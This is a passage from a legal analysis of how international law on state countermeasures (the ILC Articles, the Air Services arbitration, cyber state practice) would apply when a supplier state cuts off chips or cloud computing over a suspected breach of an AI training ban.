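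Once training starts, the date of the breach depends on the wording of the ban. Suppose the agreement prohibits any run that exceeds 10^25 operations, and a data centre performs 5 × 10^18 operations per second. It would complete about 4.3 × 10^23 operations a day and reach the limit after roughly 23 days. If the supplier state ended cloud access on day 10, the run would have used less than half of the permitted computing, and no breach would have occurred yet. If the cutoff stopped the run for good, the supplier state would have no excuse for breaking its own promise, because it would have prevented the breach needed to justify the cutoff.

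The supplier state might rely on Article 15, which covers composite acts, meaning series of actions that an obligation defines as wrongful when taken together. Examples are genocide, apartheid and systematic discrimination prohibited by a trade agreement. The breach occurs when enough of the series has taken place, but it then extends back to the first action. A limit on total computing is similar because no single operation violates it. If the run continued on other machines and passed the limit on day 23, the supplier state could argue that the breach had begun on day 1 and was therefore already under way at the cutoff on day 10.

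This argument is a weak defence of the early cutoff. According to the Commission, the status of the first action remains equivocal until enough others have followed, and a countermeasure has to respond to a breach that already exists. A court might also treat a training run as one continuous act, in which case Article 15 would not apply. Under a ban on starting any run designed to exceed the limit, the breach would occur on the first day, but the supplier state would have to prove what the developer planned, which is difficult from outside the data centre.

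The end of a training run raises a similar problem. A continuing breach lasts only as long as the wrongful conduct, even if its effects last longer. The Commission gave the example of an expropriation whose economic effects continue after the property has changed hands. A trained model is likewise an effect of the run, so the breach would normally end with the training unless the agreement also prohibited keeping or using the model. The supplier state could still take countermeasures to obtain reparation. It might demand that the suspected state delete the model, but it could hardly verify that no copies remained.

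### Whether several runs can form one breach

Some cyber operations follow one another so quickly that they may count as a single wrongful act. Dias gives the example of a distributed denial-of-service attack, which consists of many smaller attacks on one website or database. A state that has suffered the first attacks could respond to the next ones as part of a breach already under way. She considers it relevant whether the same state is behind all the attacks and how closely they are connected in time and cause.

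Suppose a developer splits a project into five runs over a few weeks, each using 40 percent of the permitted computing and starting from the model that the previous run produced. These runs are at least as closely connected as the smaller cyberattacks in Dias's example, but those attacks are themselves unlawful, whereas each run is within the limit. A close connection between lawful acts does not make them unlawful. The argument would work only if the agreement limited the total computing used for a model, in which case the breach would occur during the third run.

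If each run exceeds the limit, the first is already a breach, and the supplier state could then take countermeasures to obtain reparation. If a second run began within days and built on the first model, the supplier state could also argue that the breach was continuing and demand that it stop. That argument would be much weaker if the second run were unrelated and another company began it a year later. It also would not help the supplier state prevent the first banned run, which is the one it has the most reason to prevent.

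### Which states count as injured

Even when a breach is proven, the right to take countermeasures belongs to injured states. Article 42 covers three kinds of injury, shown in the first three rows of the table.

| Position of the responding state | Example | May it take countermeasures? |
|---|---|---|
| The other state owed the obligation to it individually | One of the two parties to a bilateral treaty | Yes |
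| The breach affects it more than the other states | A coastal state whose beaches suffer from unlawful pollution at sea | Yes |
| The breach radically changes the position of every other party | A party to a disarmament treaty | Yes |
| It shares only a collective interest in the obligation | A party to a regional human rights treaty | Unsettled |
| It has no legal interest in the obligation | A state that never joined an AI agreement | No |

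If the United States and China concluded a bilateral training ban, a banned run by either would injure the other. Under an agreement among many states, a state that later suffered an attack by the new model might be specially affected, but the run would be over by then. While training is still under way, the supplier state would probably have to rely on the rule for disarmament treaties in Article 42(b)(ii).

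This rule covers treaties in which each party's compliance depends on that of all the others. The International Law Commission gave disarmament treaties, nuclear-free-zone treaties and the Antarctic Treaty as examples. If one party to the Antarctic Treaty claimed sovereignty over an unclaimed area, it would injure all the others, even if none suffered measurable damage.

An AI training ban resembles disarmament because each party gives up military and commercial advantages on the understanding that its rivals will do the same. A large secret training run could give one party a lead that the others could not match without breaking the ban themselves. This argument would be stronger if the negotiators had presented the ban as a way to end a race.

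But if the ban exists because very capable AI systems could endanger everyone, one party's restraint is useful even when another cheats, since each additional run adds to the danger. The ban would then be closer to an environmental treaty, which parties have reason to observe even if one of them does not. The Commission also wanted to keep the category narrow and noted that not every breach of a disarmament-type treaty would qualify. A run that exceeded the limit by 5 percent, for example, would hardly change the position of every other party.

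A weaker objection is that a breach would not affect most parties' own compliance, because they could not carry out such a run anyway. It is weaker because many members of nuclear-free zones could not build a nuclear weapon either. On balance, a run far above the limit in a country with leading AI developers would probably injure every party, though a small excess probably would not.

A party injured in this way could also suspend the treaty under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention. It could suspend only its promise of chips, so that it would still be bound not to train banned models. But Article 60 requires a material breach, so it would not help a state that had acted on a false suspicion. The Convention also requires three months' notice, except in cases of special urgency.

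### States with only a collective interest

If the ban is not of the disarmament type, its parties may still share a collective interest in it. Article 48 then allows each of them to demand that the breach stop and to claim reparation on behalf of those harmed. In the Wimbledon case of 1923, Germany had refused to let a ship through the Kiel Canal. France obtained damages for the loss, while Japan, which had no economic interest in the voyage, asked only for a declaration that Germany had broken the treaty.

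The two categories can overlap. The International Law Commission used nuclear-free-zone treaties as examples of both, so calling an AI agreement a security treaty would not settle which rights its parties have. Article 48 also covers obligations owed to the international community as a whole, such as the bans on aggression, genocide and slavery. The Commission expected these obligations to change over time, but nothing suggests that they now include a limit on AI training. A state outside the AI agreement would therefore have no right to enforce that agreement.

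The Articles leave open whether a state with only a collective interest may take countermeasures. Article 54 preserves its right to take "lawful measures", a phrase the Commission chose to avoid deciding whether countermeasures are among them. The Commission found that practice up to 2001 was sparse and limited to a few states. The closest case to a chip cutoff was a 1978 US law that banned exports of goods and technology to Uganda because of genocide there. In 1986 the United States ended landing rights for South African Airways immediately, contrary to an aviation agreement, to press the apartheid government.

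Other cases are weaker evidence of such a right. In 1982 the Netherlands suspended aid it owed to Suriname under a treaty, after a crackdown on the opposition there. It argued that circumstances had fundamentally changed, not that it had a right to take countermeasures. Members of the European Community used the same argument in 1991 when they suspended a cooperation agreement with Yugoslavia.

Support for a right of states other than the victim to take countermeasures has grown since 2001. The Institute of International Law, an association of scholars, endorsed it in 2005 for grave and widely acknowledged breaches of obligations owed to the international community. Governments remain divided. In 2019, Estonia said that states could take countermeasures to support the victim of a cyber operation, while France rejected collective countermeasures. Canada said in 2022 that it had not seen enough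 state practice to conclude that international law permitted them.

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine increased support further, but in 2024 Dias still found too little evidence that states with only a collective interest had this right. Even if the right becomes established, it may not help states respond to banned AI training. Most of the support concerns wrongs with visible victims, such as invasion and mass atrocities, whereas a banned training run might not have harmed anyone yet.

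### Acting for an injured ally

An injured state with no chips to withhold may ask an ally that has them to do so. Britain made a similar request in 1982, after Argentina had taken control of the Falkland Islands, and European Community members, Australia, Canada and New Zealand restricted trade with Argentina. In 1990, European states and the United States froze Iraqi assets with the consent of Kuwait's government. But both cases involved an invasion, and the International Law Commission did not conclude from them that a request gives an ally its own right to take countermeasures.

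Dias takes a stricter view of states with no legal interest in the obligation, allowing them to help an injured state carry out its own countermeasures only if their help does not itself violate international law. An ally could therefore share intelligence about the data centre or provide technical support. It could not break its own promise to supply chips to the suspected state, even to help the injured state. If it had made no such promise and no trade rule prohibited stopping deliveries, it could do so as retorsion without any request.

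An ally that has joined the AI agreement is in a stronger position. If the ban is of the disarmament type, a serious breach injures the ally too, and it can act in its own name. It may also have a duty not to help with the run. Under Article 16, a state that knowingly assists another's breach is responsible for that assistance if the act would be unlawful for it too. The Commission's example is providing an essential facility. The ally could therefore argue that its promise of chips never covered deliveries it knew would go to a banned run. But Article 16 requires knowledge of the circumstances, so suspicion alone would not support this argument.

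## What urgency excuses under Article 52

Before an injured state takes countermeasures, Article 52(1) requires it to call on the other state to stop the breach and repair the harm, to notify that state of its decision, and to offer to negotiate. Article 52(2) allows the injured state to take "such urgent countermeasures as are necessary to preserve its rights" without first giving the notice and making the offer, which are required by paragraph 1(b). The call for compliance is in paragraph 1(a), so the text still requires it in urgent cases. Urgent countermeasures also require an actual breach.

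### The call for compliance

The call is a claim under Article 43. The supplier state would identify the training run, demand that it stop, and could say what reparation it wanted. The International Law Commission's commentary on Article 43 does not require a written claim, so a telephone call between ministers might be enough. The Commission also explained that a state that has already made its claim during negotiations does not have to repeat it. If the supplier state had complained about the same data centre weeks earlier, it would probably have met this condition before the case became urgent. A general reminder to all parties to respect the ban would probably not count, because it contains no accusation of a breach.

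Of the steps in Article 52(1), the call on the responsible State to comply with its obligations has the firmest basis in customary law. The International Court of Justice treated it as a condition for countermeasures in the Danube case. Crawford (2000), in *Third report on State responsibility*, noted that the Court did not mention prior negotiations, but that the two sides had negotiated exhaustively, so the point did not arise. He also reported that the United States and Germany denied any customary duty to negotiate before taking countermeasures, as distinct from the duty to demand cessation and reparation.

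The other state must have some opportunity to answer the call. Crawford thought a fairly short deadline would be enough where countermeasures might be justified, but he did not propose a fixed length because cases vary too much.

If a private company is conducting the training run without its government's knowledge, the state's breach may begin only when the government ignores a call to meet its obligations. In that case, a surprise cutoff would come before any breach, and urgency could not excuse it.

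### Notice and the offer to negotiate

The wrongdoer learns from the notice under Article 52(1)(b) that a countermeasure is coming and gets a last chance to change course. The Commission set no interval between the call and the notice, and accepted that a state could send both at the same time. The delay before the countermeasure may also be short.

The supplier state must offer to negotiate, but it does not have to wait for negotiations to fail. On Monday morning it could send one message demanding an end to the training run, proposing talks that afternoon, and announcing that cloud access would stop on Tuesday. Even if the suspected state agreed to talk, the supplier state could end access on Tuesday. The ordinary procedure can therefore be quick, and a state needs the urgent exception only when even a day's warning would seriously damage its position.

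### What the urgent exception protects

The Commission's main example was a freeze on bank deposits. If the injured state announces the freeze in advance, the wrongdoer can transfer the money abroad first, and the notice would then defeat its own purpose. The Commission concluded that temporary asset freezes, temporary stay orders and similar measures could qualify as urgent, depending on the circumstances.

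According to the International Law Commission, the rights a state may preserve include its rights in the subject of the dispute and its right to take countermeasures. An order keeping a disputed ship in port would protect the subject of the dispute. The bank deposits illustrate the right to take countermeasures, because the money may be unrelated to the original dispute.

Protecting the right to take countermeasures could make the exception very wide. Almost any countermeasure works less well if the target has time to prepare, so a government could claim urgency whenever surprise would increase the pressure. That would leave little of the duty to give notice. The words "urgent" and "necessary" support a narrower reading, under which the exception applies only if a warning would risk putting the measure or the disputed object out of reach. The Commission's examples fit that reading, since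 each preserves something that could otherwise disappear.

Article 52 does not say what should happen after an urgent countermeasure has begun. But once the deposits are frozen, the wrongdoer can no longer move them, so secrecy is no longer needed. A state that then stayed silent for weeks would struggle to show that its silence was necessary to preserve anything. The supplier state should therefore notify the suspected state and offer talks as soon as the cutoff is in place.

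The Commission did not explain what a state should do when the call for compliance would itself warn the other state that countermeasures may follow. For example, a government that receives a demand to return stolen money can guess that its assets may be frozen. The text still requires the injured state to make the demand, though it might do so only shortly before it acts. A shorter interval makes it harder to argue that the other state had a chance to respond.

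### The Air Services arbitration

The Commission based Article 52 on an arbitration between the United States and France over a change of aircraft in London (United Nations, *Case concerning the Air Service Agreement of 27 March 1946*, 1978). An exchange of notes in 1960 allowed US airlines to fly from the West Coast to Paris via London, but not to pick up passengers in London for Paris. Pan Am stopped flying the route in 1975. In February 1978 it told the French authorities that it would resume on 1 May with six flights a week, and that passengers would change in London from a Boeing 747 to a smaller 727.

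France refused on 14 March, arguing that the aviation agreement allowed such changes only in French or US territory. The US embassy asked France to reconsider on 22 March, but the governments did not settle the matter, and Pan Am began the flights anyway. On the first two days, French police only wrote reports. On 3 May they surrounded the plane at Orly airport and told the captain to return to London without letting the passengers off. Pan Am then suspended the flights.

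The next day the United States proposed binding arbitration, on condition that Pan Am could keep flying in the meantime. On 9 May the US Civil Aeronautics Board ordered two French airlines to file their schedules. France accepted arbitration in principle on 13 May but objected that the United States had acted before exhausting direct negotiations. On 31 May the Board issued a second order, which would have stopped Air France's three weekly flights between Los Angeles and Paris via Montreal for as long as France kept Pan Am out. The order was due to take effect on 12 July, but on 11 July the two governments signed an arbitration agreement that let Pan Am operate 95 flights in each direction while the case continued, and the Board had to withdraw its orders.

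In a binding ruling, the tribunal decided by two votes to one that Pan Am could change aircraft in London if the service remained continuous. In an advisory opinion, all three arbitrators agreed that the United States had been entitled to take its measures against the French airlines.

France had argued that the United States should have negotiated first. The tribunal found no rule against countermeasures during negotiations, especially when a state also offers a way to settle the dispute faster. But it warned of escalation and wrote that countermeasures should be "a wager on the wisdom, not on the weakness of the other Party". It added that air services form a sensitive network in which a disturbance can have wide and unforeseeable consequences. The same could be true of cloud computing, where one provider may serve hospitals and banks as well as AI developers.

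The tribunal also held that an agreement to arbitrate does not prevent a state from taking countermeasures before an arbitral tribunal can act, but the state must do everything in its power to speed up the arbitration. Once a tribunal can order interim measures that achieve the same aim, a state may no longer start countermeasures, and it may have to end existing ones to the extent that the tribunal orders it. The arbitrators left some room for self-help if a tribunal's powers were too narrow to protect the injured state.

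In assessing proportionality, the tribunal considered both Pan Am's losses compared with those the French airlines would have suffered and the principle at stake, because the United States had similar aviation agreements with many other countries. On that basis, the US measures did not appear "clearly disproportionate", though the tribunal admitted that neither side had given it enough evidence for more than a rough judgement. One arbitrator, Paul Reuter, accepted this method but thought serious doubts about proportionality remained.

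The case supports countermeasures during negotiations much better than it supports countermeasures without warning. The United States had asked France to reconsider seven weeks before the first order and ten weeks before the second, and the second order gave another six weeks' notice of the flight ban. The ban never took effect, although the Commission later described the US measure as having suspended Air France's flights to Los Angeles. The tribunal therefore approved a threat that France had time to answer, whereas an urgent cutoff would start before the suspected state could respond.

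### When a court takes over

Article 52(3) turned the tribunal's remarks on pending cases into a rule. A state may not take countermeasures, and must suspend existing ones without undue delay, if the breach has ceased and the dispute is before a court or tribunal that can make binding decisions. Both conditions must hold, so if a banned training run continued, the suspected state could not end the cutoff merely by filing a case.

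The International Law Commission reasoned that an injured state no longer needs self-help when it can ask a court for provisional measures, which are temporary orders to protect its rights. A case is pending before the International Court of Justice from the moment a state files it, even if the other side disputes jurisdiction. A case before a specially created arbitral tribunal is pending only once the tribunal exists, and appointing arbitrators can take time. Proceedings in the UN Security Council do not count, and neither would a complaint to an AI monitoring body that could only issue recommendations.

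Under Article 52(4), the duty to suspend countermeasures does not apply if the wrongdoing state fails to carry out the settlement procedure in good faith, for example by refusing to appear, disobeying an order for provisional measures or rejecting the final judgment. If a suspected state stopped its training run, went to court and then ignored an order to preserve its computer logs, it would lose this protection, and the supplier state could resume the cutoff.

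Requiring the breach to cease is a problem when the facts are in dispute. Crawford (1994), in *Counter-measures as Interim Measures*, objected to a similar condition in an earlier draft because it could force a government that sincerely denied wrongdoing into a humiliating retreat. He thought it should be enough for that government to suspend the disputed conduct and limit its harmful effects until a tribunal had ruled. His approach would let a state suspected of AI training pause the disputed computation without admitting that it was a training run. The Commission kept the word "ceased" in 2001, but a state that had actually paused the run could still argue that it met the condition.

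### From interim measures to urgent countermeasures

The Commission spent more than fifteen years considering what a state must do before taking countermeasures. In 1979, Willem Riphagen, who had presided over the Air Services tribunal, became the Commission's special rapporteur, the member who prepares drafts on a topic. His text required a state to exhaust the available procedures for peaceful settlement before taking most countermeasures. As an exception, the state could take "interim measures of protection" within its own jurisdiction until a court could decide on them.

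His successor, Gaetano Arangio-Ruiz, proposed a similar scheme in 1992. Before taking countermeasures, an injured state would have had to exhaust all amicable settlement procedures and communicate its intention in good time. The proposal again made an exception for interim measures. Crawford read it as excusing them from both conditions, but its wording excused them only from the first. A state that wanted to freeze a bank account as an interim measure would still have had to announce the freeze beforehand, which would have given the owner time to empty the account.

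In 1993 the Commission's drafting committee abandoned the distinction. Its text let a state take any countermeasure as long as it also used or offered a procedure for settling the dispute. Crawford accepted that this solved the problem of bank assets, since a freezing order is usually "waste paper" after a warning. But the text also allowed much more drastic measures without notice. He wanted countermeasures to resemble a court's temporary orders, and regretted that neither Riphagen nor Arangio-Ruiz had defined interim measures. Without a definition, a state could have called any proportionate act "interim" if it came before a court ruled.

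The Commission brought the distinction back in its 1996 draft. A state had to negotiate before taking full countermeasures, but it could immediately take "interim measures of protection" that were necessary to preserve its rights. The commentary contrasted the temporary detention of property with its confiscation, and the suspension of a licence with its revocation. On that view, a government could suspend an export licence for chips at once, but would have to negotiate before revoking it.

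Crawford reported in 2000 that governments disagreed sharply about this draft. The Czech Republic, Austria and France wanted negotiations to come first. Japan thought there would not always be time for them, and the United Kingdom called the requirement "impractical and utopian in the fast-moving modern world". The United States maintained that customary law allowed countermeasures before and during negotiations. Several governments also doubted that anyone could tell interim measures from ordinary countermeasures. Argentina saw only a difference of degree or duration, and Germany feared that states would use the new category to avoid the usual limits.

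France proposed that the injured state make a reasoned request for compliance, announce the countermeasures and agree to negotiate in good faith. From the date of the announcement, the state could provisionally take the measures needed to preserve its rights. Crawford recommended a rule along these lines. He thought that banning all countermeasures until negotiations had failed would be "a recipe for delay and prevarication", but he still saw sense in distinguishing the temporary suspension of a licence from its withdrawal.

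By then the Commission had provisionally decided not to link countermeasures to compulsory dispute settlement, according to the United Nations report on its 2000 session. Crawford objected that the link gave the alleged wrongdoer a right to go to arbitration that the injured state did not have. The drafting committee's 2000 text allowed "provisional and urgent" countermeasures but prohibited others while good-faith negotiations continued without undue delay. In 2001 the Commission deleted the word "provisional" and the prohibition on other countermeasures during negotiations.

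The final text was a compromise that required states only to offer negotiations, which some governments had opposed making compulsory, and kept prior warning as the general rule for those that wanted it. It goes further than the French proposal in letting a state act urgently before it has announced anything. Crawford had pointed out that all countermeasures are temporary, since they must end when the wrongdoer complies, so the deletion of "provisional" does not necessarily mean that urgent countermeasures can be drastic. The drafting history still favours a pause over a permanent withdrawal when a state acts without notice.

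### Secret and fast cyber operations

Cyber operations have led several governments to seek more freedom than Article 52 gives them. Some rely on urgency and so stay close to the article's text. France said in 2019 that a state that had to protect its rights could act without first informing the state responsible for a cyber operation. It thought this especially relevant online because attackers hide their tracks. The Netherlands took a similar view that year for cases that require immediate action to prevent further damage.

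Other governments also rely on secrecy. Britain's Attorney General argued in 2018 that a state should not have to expose sensitive capabilities by announcing how it will respond. Israel said in 2020 that there was no absolute duty to give advance notice of a countermeasure in cyberspace, and Norway accepted in 2021 that a state could withhold notice that might reveal its methods. The secrecy argument goes beyond Article 52(2), because a method may remain secret for years after the urgency has passed.

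The United Kingdom went further in 2021, saying that a state is not always obliged to call on the wrongdoer to comply with international law, or to give any other prior notice. The US State Department's legal adviser had taken a more cautious view in 2016, saying that an injured state must generally make a prior demand, though whether a particular demand is sufficient depends on the circumstances. Canada said in 2022 that state practice was still needed to clarify how notice works in cyberspace.

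Some of the resistance is to countermeasures in general more than to the details of notice. In 2017 Cuba rejected a draft UN report on cyber security partly because it feared the text would legitimise unilateral punishment by states claiming to be victims. A UN working group on cyber security, open to all member states, finished its work in July 2025 without settling the rules on countermeasures. The British position on the call for compliance is therefore evidence of what one government believes the law is, but it is not enough to show that customary law has changed.

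The argument from secrecy would rarely help a supplier state. The suspected state already knows that the supplier can stop chip exports or order a cloud company to suspend a customer, and it would notice either measure at once. Secrecy might matter if a warning exposed the source who had reported the training run, or a hidden way to disable chips. But a state can usually demand that a run stop without saying how it learned of the run. The argument from speed is much more relevant to AI.

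### Which cutoffs could be urgent

A finished AI model is easy to move because its weights, the numbers that training produces, are a computer file. A model with one trillion weights stored at two bytes each takes up two terabytes, which a ten-gigabit-per-second connection could copy in about 27 minutes. If the only copy were on rented machines in the supplier state, a day's notice would give the developer ample time to send it abroad. Suspending access immediately could then preserve the supplier state's chance of having the model deleted, if it was entitled to demand deletion as reparation. Suspending access after the developer has a copy elsewhere would only add pressure.

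An unfinished run is harder to move. Developers regularly save a run's progress so that they can resume after a fault. These files can be several times larger than the weights alone, but developers can still copy them within hours. However, they need a similar number of chips elsewhere to continue the run at the same speed. The case for acting without notice would be stronger if the supplier state knew that the developer had reserved such chips in another country.

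| Cutoff | What the suspected state could do after a warning | Would it preserve a right? |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing a suspected run on rented machines | Copy the saved progress and continue elsewhere | Probably, if other machines are available |
| Blocking access to the only copy of a finished model | Copy the weights | Probably, if the supplier state could claim their deletion |
| Holding chips that are about to leave the country | Take delivery before the cutoff begins | Yes, its ability to withhold those chips |
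| Refusing licences for future chips | Very little, because the supplier state still controls them | No, it only adds pressure |
| Disabling chips inside the suspected state | Disconnect them or remove the control function | Possibly, while the run continues |

Chips ready for shipment are the closest match to the Commission's bank deposits. The supplier state can withhold them only while they are within its reach, and a day's warning might be enough time for them to leave the country. If a factory will not finish the chips for six months, the supplier state can give notice now and still refuse to export them later. An order that stopped all chip exports to the suspected state would cover both kinds, and urgency might excuse the lack of notice only for the shipments about to leave.

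If warned, the suspected state could also move chips it already has to a hidden site, which would make inspection harder. A ban on new exports would not prevent this. To preserve evidence, the supplier state would need a right to urgent inspections, or records that the operator could not delete.

Pausing a job on rented machines is probably the easiest cutoff to defend as urgent. The supplier state could order the cloud provider to stop the job, keep the saved files and block their transfer for 48 hours. The state could use that time to notify the suspected state and begin talks. If the job proved lawful, the developer could resume it from the last saved point. Closing all of the country's cloud accounts would put more pressure on its government, but most of those accounts would be unrelated to the job, so closing them without notice would not help preserve the supplier state's rights.

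Even this pause would not satisfy Article 52 if the supplier state had never called for compliance. A call one hour before the pause would give the suspected state enough time to copy the two-terabyte model twice, while a call one minute before would hardly give it time to respond. The supplier state would be safest if it had complained about the run when its suspicions first arose. Otherwise it would have to rely on the British view that a state may sometimes omit the call, or show that it had never promised cloud access. If it had made no such promise, the pause would be retorsion and Article 52 would not apply.

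## Who bears the risk if there was no breach

Suppose the supplier state has promised access to rented machines but pauses a job on them, and inspectors find three weeks later that the job was lawful. The state has broken its promise and has no excuse, even if the case was urgent and its evidence looked strong when it acted.

### The own-risk rule

The International Law Commission's commentary to Article 49 sets out the own-risk rule, under which a state that takes countermeasures "acts at its peril" if its view of the other state's conduct turns out to be unfounded. The test is objective, so what matters is whether a breach occurred, not what the acting state believed. The Commission added that the same is true of the other circumstances precluding wrongfulness, such as consent and self-defence.

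The supplier state could be wrong in several ways. The data centre might have been serving a finished model to customers when the supplier state thought it was training a new one. A private company might have carried out a banned run that its government did not know about and could not reasonably have prevented. The two governments might read the agreement differently, for example on whether further training of an existing model counts towards the limit. The Commission's phrase "view of the question of wrongfulness" is broad enough to cover a state's mistakes of law as well as fact.

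The same test can favour a careless government. If the supplier state acted on a rumour and the suspected state really had broken the agreement, this condition is met. It is not met if the supplier state spent days checking good evidence and was still wrong. Evidence that emerges after the cutoff should also count, since the question is whether the suspected state had broken the agreement by then.

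A plea of necessity would probably not excuse a mistaken supplier state either. Article 25 allows a state to break an obligation if this is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril, even if nobody else has committed a breach. But the Commission's commentary requires the peril to be objectively established. It allows for some uncertainty about the future if the evidence reasonably available at the time clearly establishes the danger. That might cover uncertainty about what a very capable model would do, but the supplier state is unsure whether anyone is training such a model at all.

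### What the Air Services tribunal meant

One sentence in the Air Services award appears to support a more lenient test. The tribunal wrote that "each State establishes for itself its legal situation vis-à-vis other States". Read alone, this could mean that the United States was entitled to act on its own interpretation of the aviation agreement whether or not France had violated it.

The International Law Commission rejected that reading in a footnote, noting that the tribunal went on to find that France had breached the agreement and that the US response met the conditions for countermeasures. Because the United States turned out to be right, the tribunal never decided whether an unjustified belief in a breach would have been enough. The award therefore neither supports nor refutes the lenient test.

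The tribunal's sentence makes sense as a description of how disputes begin, because when no court is available, each government has to decide for itself whether another has broken a treaty. Robert Rosenstock, the American member of the International Law Commission, made a similar point in a debate recorded in its *Summary record of the 2468th meeting* (1996). He said that an injured state's evaluation is always subjective and that the state resorts to countermeasures at its own risk. He therefore objected to wording that might suggest a state could use objective criteria to tell in advance whether its countermeasures were lawful.

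A state may decide first, but its decision can still be wrong. Crawford argued in 1994 that a state taking countermeasures puts in dispute the legality of both its own conduct and the conduct it is answering. Neither side should be able to insist on its own judgment of either question. In his view, a state could not justify an unlawful response merely by asserting that it believed the other state had acted unlawfully.

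### The case for excusing an honest mistake

The best argument against the strict rule is that a government has to choose before any court can rule, and often before anyone can establish the facts. After the WannaCry ransomware attack of May 2017, which affected more than 230,000 computers in 150 countries, the United States took until December to attribute it publicly to North Korea. Finlay and Payne, in *The Attribution Problem and Cyber Armed Attacks* (2019), use this delay to show how poorly the usual legal tests fit fast attacks by hidden attackers. A supplier state that waited seven months for certainty would probably find that the training run had already finished. If it acts at once and is mistaken, it may become the wrongdoer even if it was as careful as the time allowed. The caution this risk encourages benefits a state that breaks the agreement and hides it well.

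CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia, concluded that a mistake is not an excuse in the law of state responsibility. Its *Mistake of fact (Law of State responsibility)*, an entry in the online Cyber Law Toolkit, cites only a few opinions to the contrary, often with little argument behind them, and lists a passage in one of Crawford's later reports as an example. The entry also gives two examples from other areas of international law where mistakes do matter. A state can escape a treaty if it agreed to it because of an error about an essential fact, and a defendant at the International Criminal Court can rely on a mistake of fact that rules out the required intent.

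A more modest proposal would keep the mistaken cutoff unlawful but let good faith reduce the state's responsibility. Dias reports suggestions to this effect, citing the commentary to the Commission's 1996 draft, Arangio-Ruiz's 1992 report, an essay by Omer Elagab, an article by Lori Damrosch on the Air Services dispute and a book by Mary Ellen O'Connell. Not all of these sources oppose the objective test. Dias cites the same paragraph of Arangio-Ruiz's report in support of that test, and CCDCOE cites O'Connell's book for the view that a mistake of fact does not excuse a breach. The two positions are compatible, because a mistake could affect how much a state owes without making its act lawful.

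Some governments have used language that sounds closer to a full excuse. In statements collected in CCDCOE's *Countermeasures*, Canada said in 2022 that a state should have "reasonable grounds to believe" that the other state was responsible, and the Czech Republic said in 2024 that a state must be reasonable in its assessment and attribute the act with sufficient certainty. Both governments were describing what a state should know before it acts, and neither said that a reasonable mistake would make the countermeasure lawful.

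Several governments have accepted the strict rule much more clearly. The US State Department's legal adviser warned in 2016 that a state taking countermeasures might be held responsible if no wrongful act had occurred or if it had blamed the wrong state. Finland said in 2020 that governments should rely on solid evidence because a countermeasure would otherwise be a wrongful act. Norway suggested in 2021 that a state in doubt about attribution might prefer retorsion.

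In 2020, the general counsel of the US Defense Department said that the United States may have to respond to a cyber threat before it is apparent that the act is wrongful and attributable to a state. He believed such circumstances were common and said that countermeasures would not be available in them. A supplier state with three suspicious signs and no inspection report would be in much the same position.

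Finlay and Payne propose lowering the threshold of attribution for non-forcible responses to the most serious cyberattacks, while keeping a strict test for the use of force. A state could then take countermeasures against the country an attack came from, even without evidence that its government had done more than let its territory be used. They accept the added risk of misattribution because a peaceful response to the wrong country does less damage than a military one. If the same approach applied to AI, the supplier state would not have to prove the government's role in a suspected training run. It would still have to be right that a banned run had taken place in that country.

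### Why the target should not pay

The main objection to excusing mistakes is that it would be unfair to an innocent target. A suspected state that kept its promises has lost chips or computing time it was entitled to. If honest belief were a complete excuse, that state would have no claim and would bear the whole loss from another government's error. It has little control over what foreign intelligence services infer from its electricity use. The supplier state chose to act and could weigh the evidence first, so it is fairer for it to bear the loss.

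A government can also easily claim that it believed there was a breach, and that claim is hard to disprove. A government that wanted to weaken a foreign AI industry for commercial reasons could accept weak evidence of a banned run and keep it secret. Even honest officials tend to see what they expect in ambiguous signs. In its 2021 statement, collected by CCDCOE, Brazil warned of miscalculated responses against innocent actors. It noted that states differ in their technical ability to identify the origin of a cyber operation and verify claims about it.

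Requiring the belief to be reasonable would partly answer this objection, since a court could reject a careless or invented suspicion. But an innocent state would still go uncompensated whenever the evidence against it had looked good. Although the strict rule may discourage a state from stopping a real training run in time, that is a stronger reason to improve inspections or share the loss by agreement than to make the innocent state bear the loss alone.

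### A state deceived into retaliating

In CCDCOE's *Scenario 21*, another hypothetical case from the Cyber Law Toolkit, State A tricks State B into retaliating against A's competitor, State C. A's intelligence agency attacks B's national grid control centre and deletes system files, causing local power cuts and disabling online government services in some regions for about a week. The agency built the malware from code and tools that point to C, and B's intelligence services trace the attack to C. B publicly accuses C, then attacks the servers of C's electricity authority and causes power cuts across the country.

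CCDCOE concluded that B is responsible to C. Since C had committed no breach, B's operation could not be a countermeasure, and no other excuse covered the mistake. B had also not called on C to comply, given notice or offered negotiations, but its defence would have failed even if it had done all three. B is responsible even though the evidence was persuasive and another state had fabricated it.

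C cannot recover its losses from A because, according to CCDCOE, A is responsible for its attack on B but not for B's attack on C. A did not direct or coerce B, which remained free to decide how to respond. Their relationship did not amount to assistance either, because B was unaware of the plan. CCDCOE also found no general rule against misleading another state into an unlawful act. B could claim reparation from A for the damage to its own grid. To recover what it owed C as well, B would have to show that A's attack, not its own decision to retaliate, caused that debt.

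A rival that wanted the suspected state to lose its chips could try something similar by leaking false purchase records. A supplier state that believed them would be in B's position. The result might be different if the rival used a shell company to carry out a real banned run in the suspected state. If that state's government had failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the run, it would have breached its own duty, and the supplier state would have been right about the breach but wrong about who was behind the run.

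The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a non-binding restatement of the law on cyber operations by an international group of experts, makes no exception for a state that was deceived. CCDCOE cites the manual's commentary on countermeasures to support the rule that a state may be responsible for a response based on misattribution. But the manual's experts and CCDCOE both relied heavily on the ILC Articles, so their agreement is only limited evidence that the rule is part of customary law. The statements by the United States, Finland and Norway are better evidence because they come from governments that might themselves be held responsible for a mistake.

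The International Court of Justice has also taken a strict approach to self-defence, where states act under even greater pressure. In the Oil Platforms case of 2003, the United States argued that it had attacked Iranian oil installations to protect its security. The Court called the requirement that such attacks be necessary "strict and objective", leaving no room for discretion. Lawyers still debate whether an honest mistake can excuse the use of force, so the comparison supports the own-risk rule but does not prove it.

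### What the mistaken state owes

The supplier state must end the cutoff and resume the deliveries or access it had promised. Because the cutoff was unlawful from its first day, the supplier state also owes reparation for the time before it discovered its mistake. Releasing the withheld chips would not make up for three lost weeks of computing, so the state must also pay compensation under Article 36 for financial damage, including lost profits that the claimant can prove. The suspected state may claim for losses suffered by its companies. Satisfaction, such as a formal apology, may also be due for harm that money does not repair.

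Good faith would probably do little to reduce the compensation. Under the Articles, compensation covers the damage a breach caused and is not meant to punish, and the lost weeks cost the developer the same whether or not the supplier state was honest. An honest mistake might matter more to satisfaction, because a tribunal could find that a declaration of the breach was enough. It could also help in negotiations, where the suspected state might accept less than its full loss from a government that admitted the error quickly.

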